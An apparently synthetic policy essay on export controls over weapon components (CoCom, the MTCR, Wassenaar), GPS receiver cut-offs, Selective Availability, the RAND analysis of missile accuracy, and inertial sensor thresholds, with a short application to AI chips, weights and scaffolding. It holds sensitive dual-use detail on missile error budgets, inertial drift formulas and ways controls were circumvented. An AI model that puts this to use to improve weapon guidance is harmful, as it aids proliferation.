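# Controlling dangerous systems by controlling their components: evidence from navigation and sensor exports, and what it implies for AI

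## What is a component control, and what must be true for it to work?

A component control is a legal or technical restriction on a part, meant to stop people from building a dangerous system with it or to make that system less capable. The United States and its allies began to coordinate such controls in 1949. Governments have since applied them to many parts of missiles and other guided weapons, including satellite navigation receivers, gyroscopes, accelerometers and thermal cameras. Most of these parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military uses, so the controls also affect airlines, surveyors and carmakers. In October 2022 the United States placed similar restrictions on the processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI.

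Governments regulate components because a ban on selling finished weapons achieves little against a country able to build its own. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, judged in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that most of the countries then suspected of seeking weapons of mass destruction could probably turn small aeroplanes into simple cruise missiles. Such countries tend to lack a few ingredients that are difficult to make or obtain. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Producing the uranium or plutonium for a primitive bomb is harder than designing one, so restrictions on the equipment for making that material hamper every bomb design. Pakistan, for example, had to abandon its work on plutonium when foreign help ended.

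In 1976 a US defence task force took this reasoning further, urging officials to shift their attention from end products to know-how, "keystone" equipment and complete factories. Congress endorsed the advice in 1979 (Wallerstein and Snyder, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, 1991). Controlling components is difficult because a part useful in many weapons is usually useful in many civil products too, and the civil market may grow far larger than the military one.

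### The control regimes

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began in 1949 as an informal body associated with NATO. Western governments did not think they could match the Warsaw Pact in troops and tanks, so they relied on better weapons, an advantage that would last only while the other side lacked the technology. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), CoCom had 17 member countries, which kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods and made every decision by consensus. Any member could therefore veto a licence for a listed item. CoCom ended on 31 March 1994.

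The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. By its own account, it is an informal understanding with no binding obligations and no means of verification. Its control list has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, as well as major subsystems such as engines and guidance sets. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting any of these. Category II includes smaller parts such as navigation instruments, flight controls, avionics and computers. Most of these have uses outside missiles, and each government decides case by case whether to allow their export. Since 2003, members have also had to operate an end-use control, which restricts an item based on who will use it and for what, regardless of its performance.

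CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It started work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia, and now has 42. Its members last amended their control lists in December 2025. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, stresses that Wassenaar, unlike CoCom, has no fixed target and gives no member a veto over another's exports. The newer regimes are therefore broader and looser than CoCom, and both include Russia, the country CoCom's founders most wanted to keep technology from.

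Each government puts these agreements into its own law. In the United States, the State Department licenses items on a munitions list, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. The two lists have never been clearly separated, and Commerce also licenses some defence articles.

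### Three forms of control

These regimes mostly work by requiring an export licence for any part whose measurable performance reaches a set threshold. Trade below the threshold is largely free. For parts that need a licence, officials look at the buyer, the quantity and the stated purpose. These checks happen at export, and afterwards the control depends on paperwork and the honesty of whoever holds the part.

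A built-in limit is a restriction designed into a component, such as the speed cut-off in a civil satellite navigation receiver. Because the limit is in the component, it still applies to someone who stole the component or bought it through a chain of resellers. It works only if every maker installs it and users cannot remove it.

The remaining form of control degrades a service that the part relies on, rather than restricting the part itself. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civil GPS signal less accurate, a policy known as Selective Availability. This kind of measure affects every receiver that uses the signal, without any customs inspections. However, it also worsens the service for every honest user, and it becomes ineffective once another operator offers a better signal.

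### Five conditions

Officials have long had checklists for choosing which parts to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) restricts its dual-use list to "major or key elements" of military capability, and its members also consider whether other countries supply the item, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) found that such controls assume governments can know whom to target, control the transfer and define the item. Combining these lists and accounting for time gives five conditions: the part is necessary to the weapon; its makers are few and cooperate; a measurement separates dangerous versions from harmless ones; officials can detect diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold part to a forbidden user, usually through intermediaries; and substitutes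 arrive slowly.

Whether a component is necessary depends on what the builder is trying to make and how. South Africa developed a uranium enrichment method that relied less on imports, though it still had clandestine foreign help. In missiles, a part may be indispensable to an accurate design but unnecessary for a crude one. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that missile controls could not stop the countries of most concern from delivering a warhead, because those countries already owned combat aircraft. The controls could limit trade in more advanced technology, such as precision guidance and long-range multistage rockets.

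The requirement that a component have few makers, all of them cooperating, is hard to meet. Even in 1994, there were hardly any weapons-related technologies that only the United States produced. Newly industrialising countries had learned to make goods on CoCom's list, so its members, the National Academies observed, had to either stop controlling those goods or bring the new producers into the system. This problem is called foreign availability, meaning that makers outside the controlling countries can supply a comparable part. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, has testified that controls by one country alone are sometimes warranted but eventually become ineffective and counterproductive.

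Suppliers that promise to follow a control's rules may still disagree about what the rules cover. Russia had promised to follow the MTCR's rules but still planned to sell India cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them, arguing that the engines suited only space launchers. The United States disagreed. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold further production technology but kept the sale of four engines. By then, much of the documentation had already reached India.

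That quarrel was partly about measurement. The MTCR itself describes the technology in a space launcher as virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile, so technical specifications cannot distinguish them. Range and payload can be measured, but a builder can trade one for the other, so the guidelines call for governments to consider what a rocket could do with a different load. The problem is harder with computers, because a threshold on the speed of one machine does not capture what a hundred can do together. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. *Building on the Basics*, a study of American computer controls in the 1990s, concluded that governments could not effectively control the export of certain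 systems.

Detecting diversion is easiest when the part is large, expensive and rare. Wassenaar recommends an end-user statement, a promise not to re-export, confirmation of delivery and, where necessary, a check after shipment for its most sensitive items. These measures suit a machine tool that weighs several tonnes and stays in one building, but nobody can visit every buyer of a part that sells by the million. Even for machine tools, controls can fail. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair of the 1980s, companies from two CoCom countries illegally sold precision milling machines to the Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment found that American checks on buyers had been "poorly planned and executed" and expected them to remain of limited use for many kinds of export.

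As for substitutes, the National Academies estimated that the West had on average never kept a technological lead of more than eight years over the Soviet Union. They therefore proposed that an item leave the CoCom list automatically eight years after the first commercial shipment of a product with that performance, unless the members voted unanimously to keep it for up to eight more. Such a rule is attractive because it shifts the burden of argument to officials who want to keep an old threshold, whereas under consensus it fell on those who wanted to drop it.

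Few parts meet all five conditions. Equipment for enriching uranium comes close, while the ordinary computers of the 1990s failed the conditions on makers and measurement, and probably the one on diversion. Defenders of missile controls most often cite as a success the Condor, a solid-fuelled missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Export controls blocked the transfer of its technology to Iraq, and the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* credits the regime with helping to slow or stop the project. This is decent evidence that governments can obstruct a large programme with a few identifiable suppliers, but much weaker evidence that they can control a cheap part with many makers.

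### Four effects, and what a higher price does

A control that lets some parts through may still be worth having, because it can deny the builder a part altogether, delay its arrival, raise its price, or force the builder to accept lower quality. The Office of Technology Assessment described how these effects combine in practice. A smuggler has to find an unscrupulous seller and pay extra, and may be able to get a few parts but not many. Diverted equipment comes without spare parts or technical service, and the discovery of one deal may alert the exporting governments to the whole programme.

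The value of delay depends on how somebody uses the time. Without export controls, the office suggested, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait, and the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes might have gone further before both countries were ready to join the non-proliferation regime. These counterfactuals are plausible but unproven, and the office thought the cost and delay that controls impose were "probably impossible to quantify". The National Academies were more sceptical. They granted that even a very leaky system would impede an adversary somewhat, but said this was not enough, because the government also had to consider trade and foreign policy. The two bodies disagreed less about the facts than about how much trade to give up in order to hinder an adversary.

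Price is probably the easiest of the four effects to overrate. Suppose a weapon costs $30,000 and contains a $250 navigation part (all figures here are invented). If a control triples the price of the part to $750, the weapon costs $30,500, an increase of 1.7%. A $30 million budget then buys 983 weapons instead of 1,000. To make the weapon 10% more expensive, the control would have to raise the price of the part to $3,250, 13 times the original.

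If one kind of part makes up 80% of a system's cost, tripling the price of that part raises the system's cost by twice 80%, or 160%, and a budget that bought 1,000 systems now buys 384. In general, if a part makes up a share *s* of the total cost and its price rises by a factor *k*, the total rises by *s* × (*k* − 1).

This calculation leaves out scarcity. If smugglers can find only 300 of the $250 parts in a year, and no substitute works, the factory can make only 300 weapons that year, however much money its owner has. A cheap part can therefore be a bottleneck because the available supply is small or of poor quality, but rarely because of its price.

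### The parts of an AI system

Three components of AI systems are candidates for the same kind of control. Data-centre chips are high-performance processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. Model weights are the numbers, stored as a file, that training produces and that determine what a model can do. Agent scaffolding is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can take a series of actions.

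So far, chips have been subject to the most familiar kind of control, a licence requirement above a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use licensing, also gave a familiar justification. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) presents the chip rules as a way to prevent or limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, including through supercomputing and AI.

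That justification covers two quite different kinds of system. One is a weapon that carries a small trained model, such as a drone that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it. The model runs on a small AI computer, a low-power board inside the drone that, like the $250 part, makes up little of the total cost. The other kind depends on the most capable models, which need large numbers of data-centre chips for both training and use. Those chips are a large part of the expense, so a higher price or a shortage directly limits how much anyone can build. Weights and scaffolding are files, which cost almost nothing to copy, so a control on them has to work by denial or delay, and it can do neither once the file is public.

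## Did limits on satellite navigation receivers keep precise guidance out of missiles?

During the 1990s, two restrictions limited how missile builders could use civil satellite navigation receivers. Manufacturers made receivers stop working above a certain speed and altitude, and the United States deliberately degraded the signal that civil receivers used. The speed and altitude limits were suited to hindering ballistic missiles, but the common short-range types gained little from satellite navigation. Cruise missiles gained far more, and most fly low and slowly enough for an ordinary receiver to keep working. The degraded signal made cruise missiles less dangerous to small targets until civil users learned to correct it.

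### How a receiver finds position and speed

The Global Positioning System, or GPS, is a constellation of about two dozen satellites that the US military built for its own forces. Each satellite broadcasts the exact time along with data on its orbit. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

Three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and an error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 m. The receiver therefore uses at least four satellites and solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its own clock error. For each satellite,

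measured distance = true distance + *c* × *b*

where *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. Because *b* is the same in every equation, the receiver can separate it from the position. It finds its speed from the Doppler effect, the small shift in a signal's frequency when the receiver moves towards or away from a satellite.

GPS satellites send a coarse signal for everyone and a more precise one that the military encrypts. *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin, 1997) contrasts this design with Transit, an earlier navigation system that the US Navy built for its missile submarines. Transit had only one coded service, and the government released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure. By 1983 it had nearly 39,000 users, only 800 of them military. With two signals, the Pentagon could let civilians use GPS and still control who received the precise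 signal. President Reagan publicly offered civilians access in 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, but McLaughlin shows that the Pentagon had planned for civil users all along.

### The cut-off at 1,000 knots and 18,000 metres

The cut-off built into receivers grew out of licensing rules. *Avionics*, a guide to an older version of the MTCR control list, gives the threshold as a speed above 515 m/s (1,000 knots) and an altitude above 18 km (60,000 feet). Under *Category 7* (2001) of the American Export Administration Regulations, a receiver needed a munitions licence from the State Department if it worked beyond the same speed and altitude, decrypted the military signal, worked with a jam-resistant antenna, or was designed for large drones. A manufacturer that wanted to sell freely therefore had good reason to make its receivers stop reporting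 a position beyond the limit.

Both texts join the two figures with "and", so a receiver needed a licence only if it worked beyond both limits at once. Some manufacturers were stricter. Raveon, which makes tracking equipment, reports in *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits* that the Trimble Copernicus receiver cuts out when either limit is passed. The difference matters to scientists who fly weather balloons, because the balloons drift well above 18 km but never come near 1,000 knots. The limits are still called "CoCom limits", although CoCom closed in 1994.

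The speed limit separates airliners from ballistic missiles very well. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 m/s, while a ballistic missile with a range of 600 km is travelling at about 2,400 m/s when its engine stops, nearly five times the limit. But a typical cruise missile flies below the speed of sound (about 340 m/s), often close to the ground, and no speed limit can exclude it without excluding airliners too.

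The control had other weaknesses. *Avionics* lists makers of such receivers in nine countries, including China, which has never joined the MTCR. It also warns that officials cannot always tell a controlled receiver from an uncontrolled one by looking at it, because the limit is in the firmware, the software stored inside the device. Two receivers with identical circuits may therefore have different legal status, and officials have to rely on the model, the serial number and the documents to tell them apart.

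The Missile Technology Control Regime has since rewritten the threshold. Entry 11.A.3 of its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers receivers for airborne use that are "capable of providing navigation information at speeds in excess of 600 m/s" (about 1,170 knots), and it no longer includes an altitude test. The change loosens the control on receivers that stop working somewhere between 515 and 600 m/s, and tightens it on those that work at higher speeds but only at low altitude, which the old wording did not cover. The entry also covers any receiver designed for a Category I rocket or drone, whatever its speed limit, and certain receivers that decrypt secure signals or resist jamming. All these receivers fall in the less strict Category II, and makers may export a receiver as part of a manned aircraft or satellite.

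### Selective Availability

The other restraint, called Selective Availability, was in the satellites. The US military made their clocks vary at random and falsified the data on their orbits, so civil receivers calculated positions with an error that kept changing. This worsened a civil receiver's official horizontal accuracy from 20–30 m to 100 m.

These figures give the radius of a circle that contains the true position at least 95% of the time. Weapons engineers prefer the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a weapon's shots fall, so the figures must be converted before they are compared with a missile's accuracy. A navigation accuracy of 100 m corresponds to a CEP of about 40 m.

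Selective Availability was intended to deny accuracy to wartime enemies, but it affected every civil receiver in the world, including those used by American soldiers. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996), the Pentagon switched it off during the 1991 Gulf War because many troops were using commercial receivers that they had bought themselves or received from their families. That was the first big war in which the measure might have hindered an enemy.

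### The RAND study: ballistic missiles

The most careful public assessment of these restraints came from RAND, an American research institute that the White House had asked to review GPS policy. In *The Global Positioning System*, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) calculated how much satellite navigation would improve an enemy's missiles and how much of that improvement Selective Availability took away. At least one analyst had suggested that GPS could make the Scud, the most widespread ballistic missile in the developing world, ten times more accurate.

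Pace and colleagues estimated how much each source of error contributes to the miss distance of the Scud B missile, both along the line of flight (downrange) and to the side (crossrange). The Scud B is a Soviet design, then more than 40 years old, that carries about a tonne for 300 km.

| Source of error | Downrange (m) | Crossrange (m) | Does GPS correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and alignment at launch | 100 | 300 | Yes |
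| Accelerometers | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| Gyroscopes | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| Alignment during boost | 100 | 200 | Yes |
| Engine cut-off | 400 | 100 | No |
| Re-entry into the atmosphere | 440 | 360 | No |
| Location of the target | 100 | 100 | No |
| **Total without GPS** | **640** | **600** | |
| **Total with GPS** | **603** | **387** | |

The totals are smaller than the sums of the columns because independent errors partly cancel. To combine them, one squares each error, adds the squares and takes the square root. A common approximation then puts the CEP at 0.589 times the sum of the downrange and crossrange totals:

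0.589 × (640 + 600) ≈ 730 m

This matches the figure in the study. If GPS removes all the errors marked "yes", what remains is

0.589 × (603 + 387) ≈ 583 m

which is an improvement of 20%. Nearly all of it is in the crossrange direction. Downrange, the two largest errors come from the engine, which does not stop at exactly the right instant, and from wind and air density during re-entry. A better position fix during the boost phase does nothing about either.

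GPS does little to help a Scud land close to its target. If shots scatter evenly in all directions, the chance of landing within a distance *r* of the aim point is 1 − 0.5 raised to the power (*r*/CEP)². For a distance of 50 m, GPS raises the Scud's chance from about 0.3% to 0.5%, so the missile is still a weapon for hitting cities.

The same arithmetic explains why degrading the signal made so little difference. Suppose the degraded signal adds an error of 100 m in each direction (an invented figure). Errors are squared before they are added, so a small one adds little to large ones. The totals rise from 603 and 387 m to 611 and 400 m, and the CEP rises from 583 to about 595 m. Pace and colleagues found the same pattern for North Korea's No Dong 1, which has a range of 1,000 km and a CEP of 1,850 m. GPS improved its accuracy by about 25%, and degrading the signal hardly changed that.

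They then found that better missiles would change the answer to some extent. For a hypothetical missile with a range of 600 km, more accurate engine control and smaller re-entry errors, the CEP was about 600 m without GPS, 215 m with the degraded signal and about 160 m with the clean signal. Selective Availability therefore made this missile's CEP about a third larger, but the degraded signal still gave seven-eighths of the improvement that the clean signal would have given.

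Intercontinental missiles stood to gain more from satellite navigation, because a small error in speed grows into a large miss over a long flight. In the study's example, a missile with a range of 10,000 km and accelerometers at the limit of the export controls would miss by about 1,900 m downrange because of errors in measuring its speed. The degraded civil signal would cut that miss to about a third. The cut-off in the receiver therefore denied the builder an off-the-shelf part that would have helped. But a country able to build an intercontinental missile can probably also build or commission a receiver without the cut-off.

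Nobody tested these calculations by firing missiles, but the authors mostly chose assumptions that favoured the attacker. For instance, they assumed that GPS would correct every error that builds up during the boost phase, an assumption they called generous. The 20% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Their conclusion that GPS is "a facilitator, not a driver, of missile proliferation" seems well supported for ballistic missiles.

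### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile is in effect a small unmanned aircraft. It flies under power all the way and can correct its course until it arrives, so its accuracy doesn't depend on engine cut-off or re-entry, as a ballistic missile's does. Long flights are a problem without GPS, because the errors of an inertial navigation system grow with time. Pace and colleagues calculated that the error of about the best inertial system a developing country could legally buy would exceed that of degraded GPS after roughly two minutes.

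For this kind of weapon the quality of the signal did matter, though how much depended on the target. Against a small building, a missile with a conventional warhead had a low chance of success with the degraded signal and a high one with the clean signal. Sturdy industrial installations required the still better accuracy of a corrected signal. Ports, warehouses and airfields are so large that the degraded signal was good enough. It was more than good enough for nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, so Selective Availability did little about the weapons that worried American planners most. (The authors' own summary places soft targets among those for which the degradation hardly mattered. That is difficult to reconcile with their results for small buildings, which seem the better guide.)

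The formula used for the Scud gives a missile with a CEP of 40 m, about what the degraded signal allows, a roughly 4% chance of landing within 10 m of the aim point. With the clean signal and a CEP of 10 m, the chance is 50%. These figures apply only if the attacker knows exactly where the target is. Pace and colleagues found that a 50 m error in the target's location made success against small targets unlikely with either signal, and that moving targets were mostly safe.

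Two defence analysts, Dennis Gormley and Scott McMahon, were more worried. In a chapter adapted from their 1995 monograph *Controlling the Spread of Land-Attack Cruise Missiles*, they argued that satellite navigation had supplied one of the main things that developing countries lacked. They expected ballistic missiles, which could use satellite corrections only until the engine stopped, to achieve a CEP of 200–300 m at best for the foreseeable future. Cruise missiles using satellite corrections, even with a crude inertial system, might arrive within a few metres of the target.

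Rockwell, an American electronics company, was selling a five-channel GPS receiver the size of a playing card for $450, or $250 in bulk. The US Army estimated that $50 million would buy at least 100 cruise missiles, but only 15 ballistic missiles with three launchers. At up to $500,000 per cruise missile, the receiver's bulk price was about 0.05% of the cost. A control that tripled that price would have added only 0.1% to the cost of the missile. The receiver was not scarce, so limiting its sale could not create a bottleneck either.

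Gormley and McMahon thought that the MTCR was poorly designed for controlling cruise missiles. Its main threshold, a 500 kg payload carried 300 km, suits ballistic missiles because their range is hard to extend. A cruise missile that flies 1,000 km uses fundamentally the same technology as one with a very short range, so a buyer could start with a permitted anti-ship missile and extend its range. The regime also exempts manned aircraft, although their airframes, engines, autopilots and navigation systems are largely interchangeable with those of cruise missiles.

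They argued that the difficulty of combining the parts into a reliable weapon held many countries back. They criticised analysts who looked at GPS alone and concluded that cruise missiles would soon be everywhere. They recommended that the MTCR concentrate on stealth technology and advanced engines, which were produced almost exclusively by its members and a few other states open to persuasion. In terms of the five conditions set out earlier, they wanted to move the control from a part with many makers to parts with few.

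The two studies agree on most of the engineering but disagree about how large the danger was. Pace and colleagues thought it manageable, partly because likely adversaries had only tens to low hundreds of precision weapons. By comparison, the United States had fired 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iraq in 1991, and each important aim point might need two to six missiles. Gormley and McMahon expected low prices to let adversaries build more. The disagreement was therefore about how many such weapons a hostile country could build, and controls on receivers had almost no effect on that number.

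### How the restraints weakened

Civil users got around Selective Availability with differential correction. An operator places a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. The receiver compares the signals that arrive with those that should have arrived, and a transmitter broadcasts the difference. Other receivers in the area use the same satellites, with the same false clocks, so they can subtract the error. The correction removes the deliberate error and most of the natural ones.

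*A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a shorter paper on the same research, reports an improvement in accuracy from about 100 m to 5–10 m or less, which was better than the 20 m it gives for the encrypted military signal. McLaughlin reports that some commercial services claimed 45 cm.

The US government built many of the correction systems itself, so taxpayers paid for both the error and its removal. The Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were setting up correction stations for shipping, and the Federal Aviation Administration wanted a satellite-based version to cover the whole continent. *Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (McGee, 1999) describes these as countermeasures by other government agencies against the Defense Department's policy. The agencies had good reasons, since an error of 100 m is harmless in mid-ocean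 but dangerous at a harbour entrance or on the approach to a runway.

Pace and colleagues suspected that the policy had even sped up the change by giving civil users a reason to adopt corrections they might otherwise have done without. The United States could not easily suppress the stations, because many would be in neutral countries and ships and aircraft would depend on them for safety. In a simulation of Northeast Asia, 13 transmitters of only 120 watts each covered large areas, and their signals reached farther at night. Pace and colleagues thought that once such networks existed, hostile weapons that used them might appear within 12–18 months.

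Other countries' satellites weakened the restraint further. Russia was completing GLONASS, a system much like GPS. Gormley and McMahon reported that Honeywell and Northwest Airlines had already tested receivers that combined the two, with errors below 20 m. Pace and colleagues warned in 1995 that the United States could not count on keeping a monopoly. The current MTCR entry lists six systems: GPS, GLONASS, Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou, and regional systems run by India and Japan. No single government can now degrade all the signals a combined receiver uses.

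The GPS market grew far larger than the Pentagon had expected. In 1977 and 1978, defence officials told Congress to expect about 27,000 military users. By 1995, civil sales were already about three times military sales. By May 2000, there were more than 4 million GPS users worldwide, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). With that many users, checking individual buyers was unworkable. The growth also created a political constituency because, as Pace and colleagues remarked, "each U.S. user of GPS is a potential voter".

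This growth brought gains for security as well as losses. McLaughlin, a naval officer, began his research suspecting that commercial interests had taken GPS away from the military, but he came to the opposite view. Civil demand had made receivers cheaper and better, and the armed forces bought them too. Controls strict enough to keep the civil market small would have sacrificed that benefit.

Differential correction and rival constellations undermined the degraded signal but not the cut-off in the receiver, which software receivers made harder to enforce. In a conventional receiver, a specialised chip and its firmware turn the satellite signals into a position, and the chip's maker decides what limits to include. In a software receiver, a program on a general-purpose computer does most of this processing, so the programmer decides, and there may be no manufacturer for a government to regulate.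 The MTCR list includes software specially designed for the receivers it controls, but it exempts technology already in the public domain. The limit works only if everyone who makes a receiver installs it, and that group now includes anyone with the skill to write the program.

### Why the United States stopped degrading the signal

In March 1996 the US government promised to end Selective Availability within ten years. It did so on 2 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, President Clinton (2000) said civil users would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately.

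In its announcement, the White House said that ending the degradation would benefit transport safety, science and business worldwide. It also said that threat assessments had concluded the change would have "minimal impact on national security", and that the military had shown it could deny GPS signals to an enemy within one region. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported several competing explanations, including that the administration wanted to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign.

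Electoral politics may have influenced the date, but the official reasons are credible because others had set them out years earlier. Pace and colleagues found in 1995 that degrading the signal was of limited use in the long run and might encourage competitors to GPS. They did not recommend ending the practice immediately, because they wanted the military to develop ways of jamming the signal locally first. By 2000 the military could do that, and differential corrections had spread further. The government replaced a measure that inconvenienced millions of people every day with one that it could use in a particular place during a war.

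Foreign governments had also disliked depending on a system whose operator deliberately introduced errors. McGee reported that some feared it might eventually give the United States a form of control over them. If the decision was partly an attempt to discourage rival systems, it failed, since the MTCR entry lists rival constellations. No one can know whether those systems would have arrived sooner if the degradation had continued.

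The change has proved permanent. *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, says the country has no intention of using the feature again. An archived version of the page records that in September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature.

### What stayed restricted

The public still cannot use the encrypted signal, because receivers need a cryptographic key that the Defense Department issues only to American forces, some other government agencies and selected allies. This is a much stronger control than a cut-off in a civil receiver, because copied hardware cannot use the signal without the key, and only the department issues keys. Corrected civil signals can now be at least as accurate, so the key mainly restricts access to a signal that is harder to jam and very hard to counterfeit.

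Jam-resistant antennas became more important for the same reason. Satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and in tests in the 1990s a one-watt jammer could disrupt a commercial receiver 22 km away. A jam-resistant antenna combines several receiving elements so that it picks up very little from the jammer's direction but still receives the satellites. Pace and colleagues put the benefit at 10–30 decibels, so the jammer needs 10 to 1,000 times as much power for the same effect. In open space, where a signal weakens with the square of the distance, the one-watt jammer's range would shrink from 22 km to between 700 m and 7 km.

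A government that relies on jamming instead of a degraded signal therefore has a strong interest in keeping anti-jam antennas away from its enemies. The MTCR entry covers airborne receivers "specially designed to employ anti-jam features", but it exempts equipment designed for commercial, civil or safety-of-life services. The exemption depends on what the equipment was designed for, and the entry sets no threshold for the number of antenna elements or the strength of the protection. That was workable while almost nobody outside the armed forces needed such an antenna, but GPS jamming near airports and straits gives airlines and shipping companies a reason to buy them too. If enough of them do, officials will have to judge an antenna by its maker's stated intentions, or choose a performance threshold and defend it as civil demand grows.

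## What happened to controls on gyroscopes and accelerometers once airliners, cars and phones used them?

When jamming blocks a weapon's satellite signal, the weapon has to navigate with inertial sensors. These are gyroscopes (gyros), which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure acceleration. Neither needs an outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam them. Governments have long required licences to export the better ones. As cheap versions spread through civil products, governments relaxed the thresholds for mid-range sensors but kept those for the most accurate. Smugglers still obtained some of the accurate ones. The best-known American case over a cheaper gyro ended with a fine for selling airliners that contained it.

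### Why inertial errors grow

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and speed. Three accelerometers at right angles to each other measure its acceleration. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to find the speed, then adds up the speed to find the distance travelled. Gyroscopes track which way the accelerometers are pointing.

Small errors add up in the same way. If an accelerometer always reads too high by an amount *b*, known as its bias, the error in position after a time *t* is

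error = ½ × *b* × *t*²

A bias of one thousandth of gravity (0.0098 m/s²) gives an error of about 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

Gyro errors grow even faster. As a gyro drifts, the computed direction of "down" slowly tilts, and the computer mistakes a small part of gravity for forward acceleration. If the gyro drifts at a rate ω (in radians per second) and *g* is the strength of gravity,

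error = ⅙ × *g* × ω × *t*³

A drift of half a degree per hour therefore causes an error of less than a metre after one minute but about 860 m after ten. Both formulas hold for flights of several minutes. On longer flights, an error in position makes the computer use a slightly wrong direction for gravity, which partly cancels the error. Manufacturers therefore rate aircraft systems by how many nautical miles of error they build up per hour.

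Satellite fixes stop this growth. With a fix every second, a bias of one thousandth of gravity adds only 5 mm of error before the next fix, and a sensor ten times worse adds 5 cm. The computer can also compare each fix with its own prediction, estimate the bias and subtract it. *Item 9 Navigation Equipment*, a chapter of a guide to an older MTCR control list, explains that missiles with satellite receivers, star sensors or terrain-matching sensors can use cheaper gyros and accelerometers for this reason. If jamming cuts off the fixes, the error grows again, and a cruise missile with an uncorrected bias of one thousandth of gravity would be about 280 m off after four minutes.

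### Grades and thresholds

Engineers sort inertial sensors into rough grades, whose boundaries vary by manufacturer. The table shows the error calculated from the formula above, using a round figure for gyro drift in each grade.

| Grade | Gyro drift (degrees per hour) | Error after 1 minute | Error after 10 minutes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 100 | 170 m | 170 km | Phones, toys |
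| Tactical | 1 | 1.7 m | 1.7 km | Short-range guided weapons |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 2 cm | 17 m | Airliners, military aircraft |
| Strategic | 0.001 | 2 mm | 1.7 m | Long-range nuclear missiles |

Calibration accounts for much of the price of a good sensor. The manufacturer tests each unit exhaustively and records the errors in its readings so that the computer can correct them. As with satellite receivers, officials cannot tell what an accelerometer is suited for from its appearance. *Item 9 Navigation Equipment* treats the amount of calibration data packed with it as a key indicator of possible missile use.

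The MTCR threshold for gyros falls between the tactical and navigation grades. Hong Kong's strategic commodities list, amended in 2025, includes the MTCR's limits and uses the same entry numbers as the American Export Administration Regulations. Under that list, a gyro usable in a missile with a range of more than 300 km needs a licence if its drift is stable to better than 0.5 degrees per hour. An accelerometer for such a missile needs one if its bias stays within 1,250 millionths of gravity over a year and its scale factor, the ratio of its reading to the true acceleration, is similarly steady.

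An accelerometer exactly at that limit is good enough for a crude ballistic missile. Suppose the engine burns for one minute and the missile then coasts for four (invented figures). The computed speed is wrong by 0.7 m/s when the engine stops, so the missile lands about 200 m off. In the RAND study described earlier, engine cut-off and re-entry each contributed at least twice that much to the Scud B's downrange miss. The threshold therefore hinders a country that wants an accurate missile much more than one that would accept any missile.

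Other entries cover complete navigation systems. An aircraft system needs a licence if, without satellite positioning, its error grows by 0.8 nautical miles (about 1.5 km) per hour or less, measured as circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the position errors fall. One degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 60 nautical miles, so a gyro drift of 0.01 degrees per hour corresponds to roughly 0.6 nautical miles per hour, which puts the limit at about navigation grade. The limit is 0.5% of the distance travelled for land vehicles and one nautical mile in 24 hours for ships.

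A system with a built-in satellite receiver needs a licence if its position stays accurate to within 10 m for up to four minutes after losing the signal. By the first formula, its uncorrected bias can be no more than about 35 millionths of gravity. This entry comes closest to describing a weapon that can fly through jamming, but a good airliner system may also meet it. The list therefore exempts equipment that aviation authorities have certified for civil aircraft.

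### Iraq's gyroscopes

In 1993 Iraq was under a UN embargo, and the Security Council had forbidden it missiles with a range of more than 150 km. Its engineers still had orders to build a new, more accurate missile, and its agents went to Russia for the guidance parts. *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998) reconstructs what followed. The main buyer was Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman who had reportedly sold Iraq information from computers looted in Kuwait. An Iraqi postgraduate at Moscow State University introduced him to people there, one of whom put him in touch with an accountant at a plant in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow.

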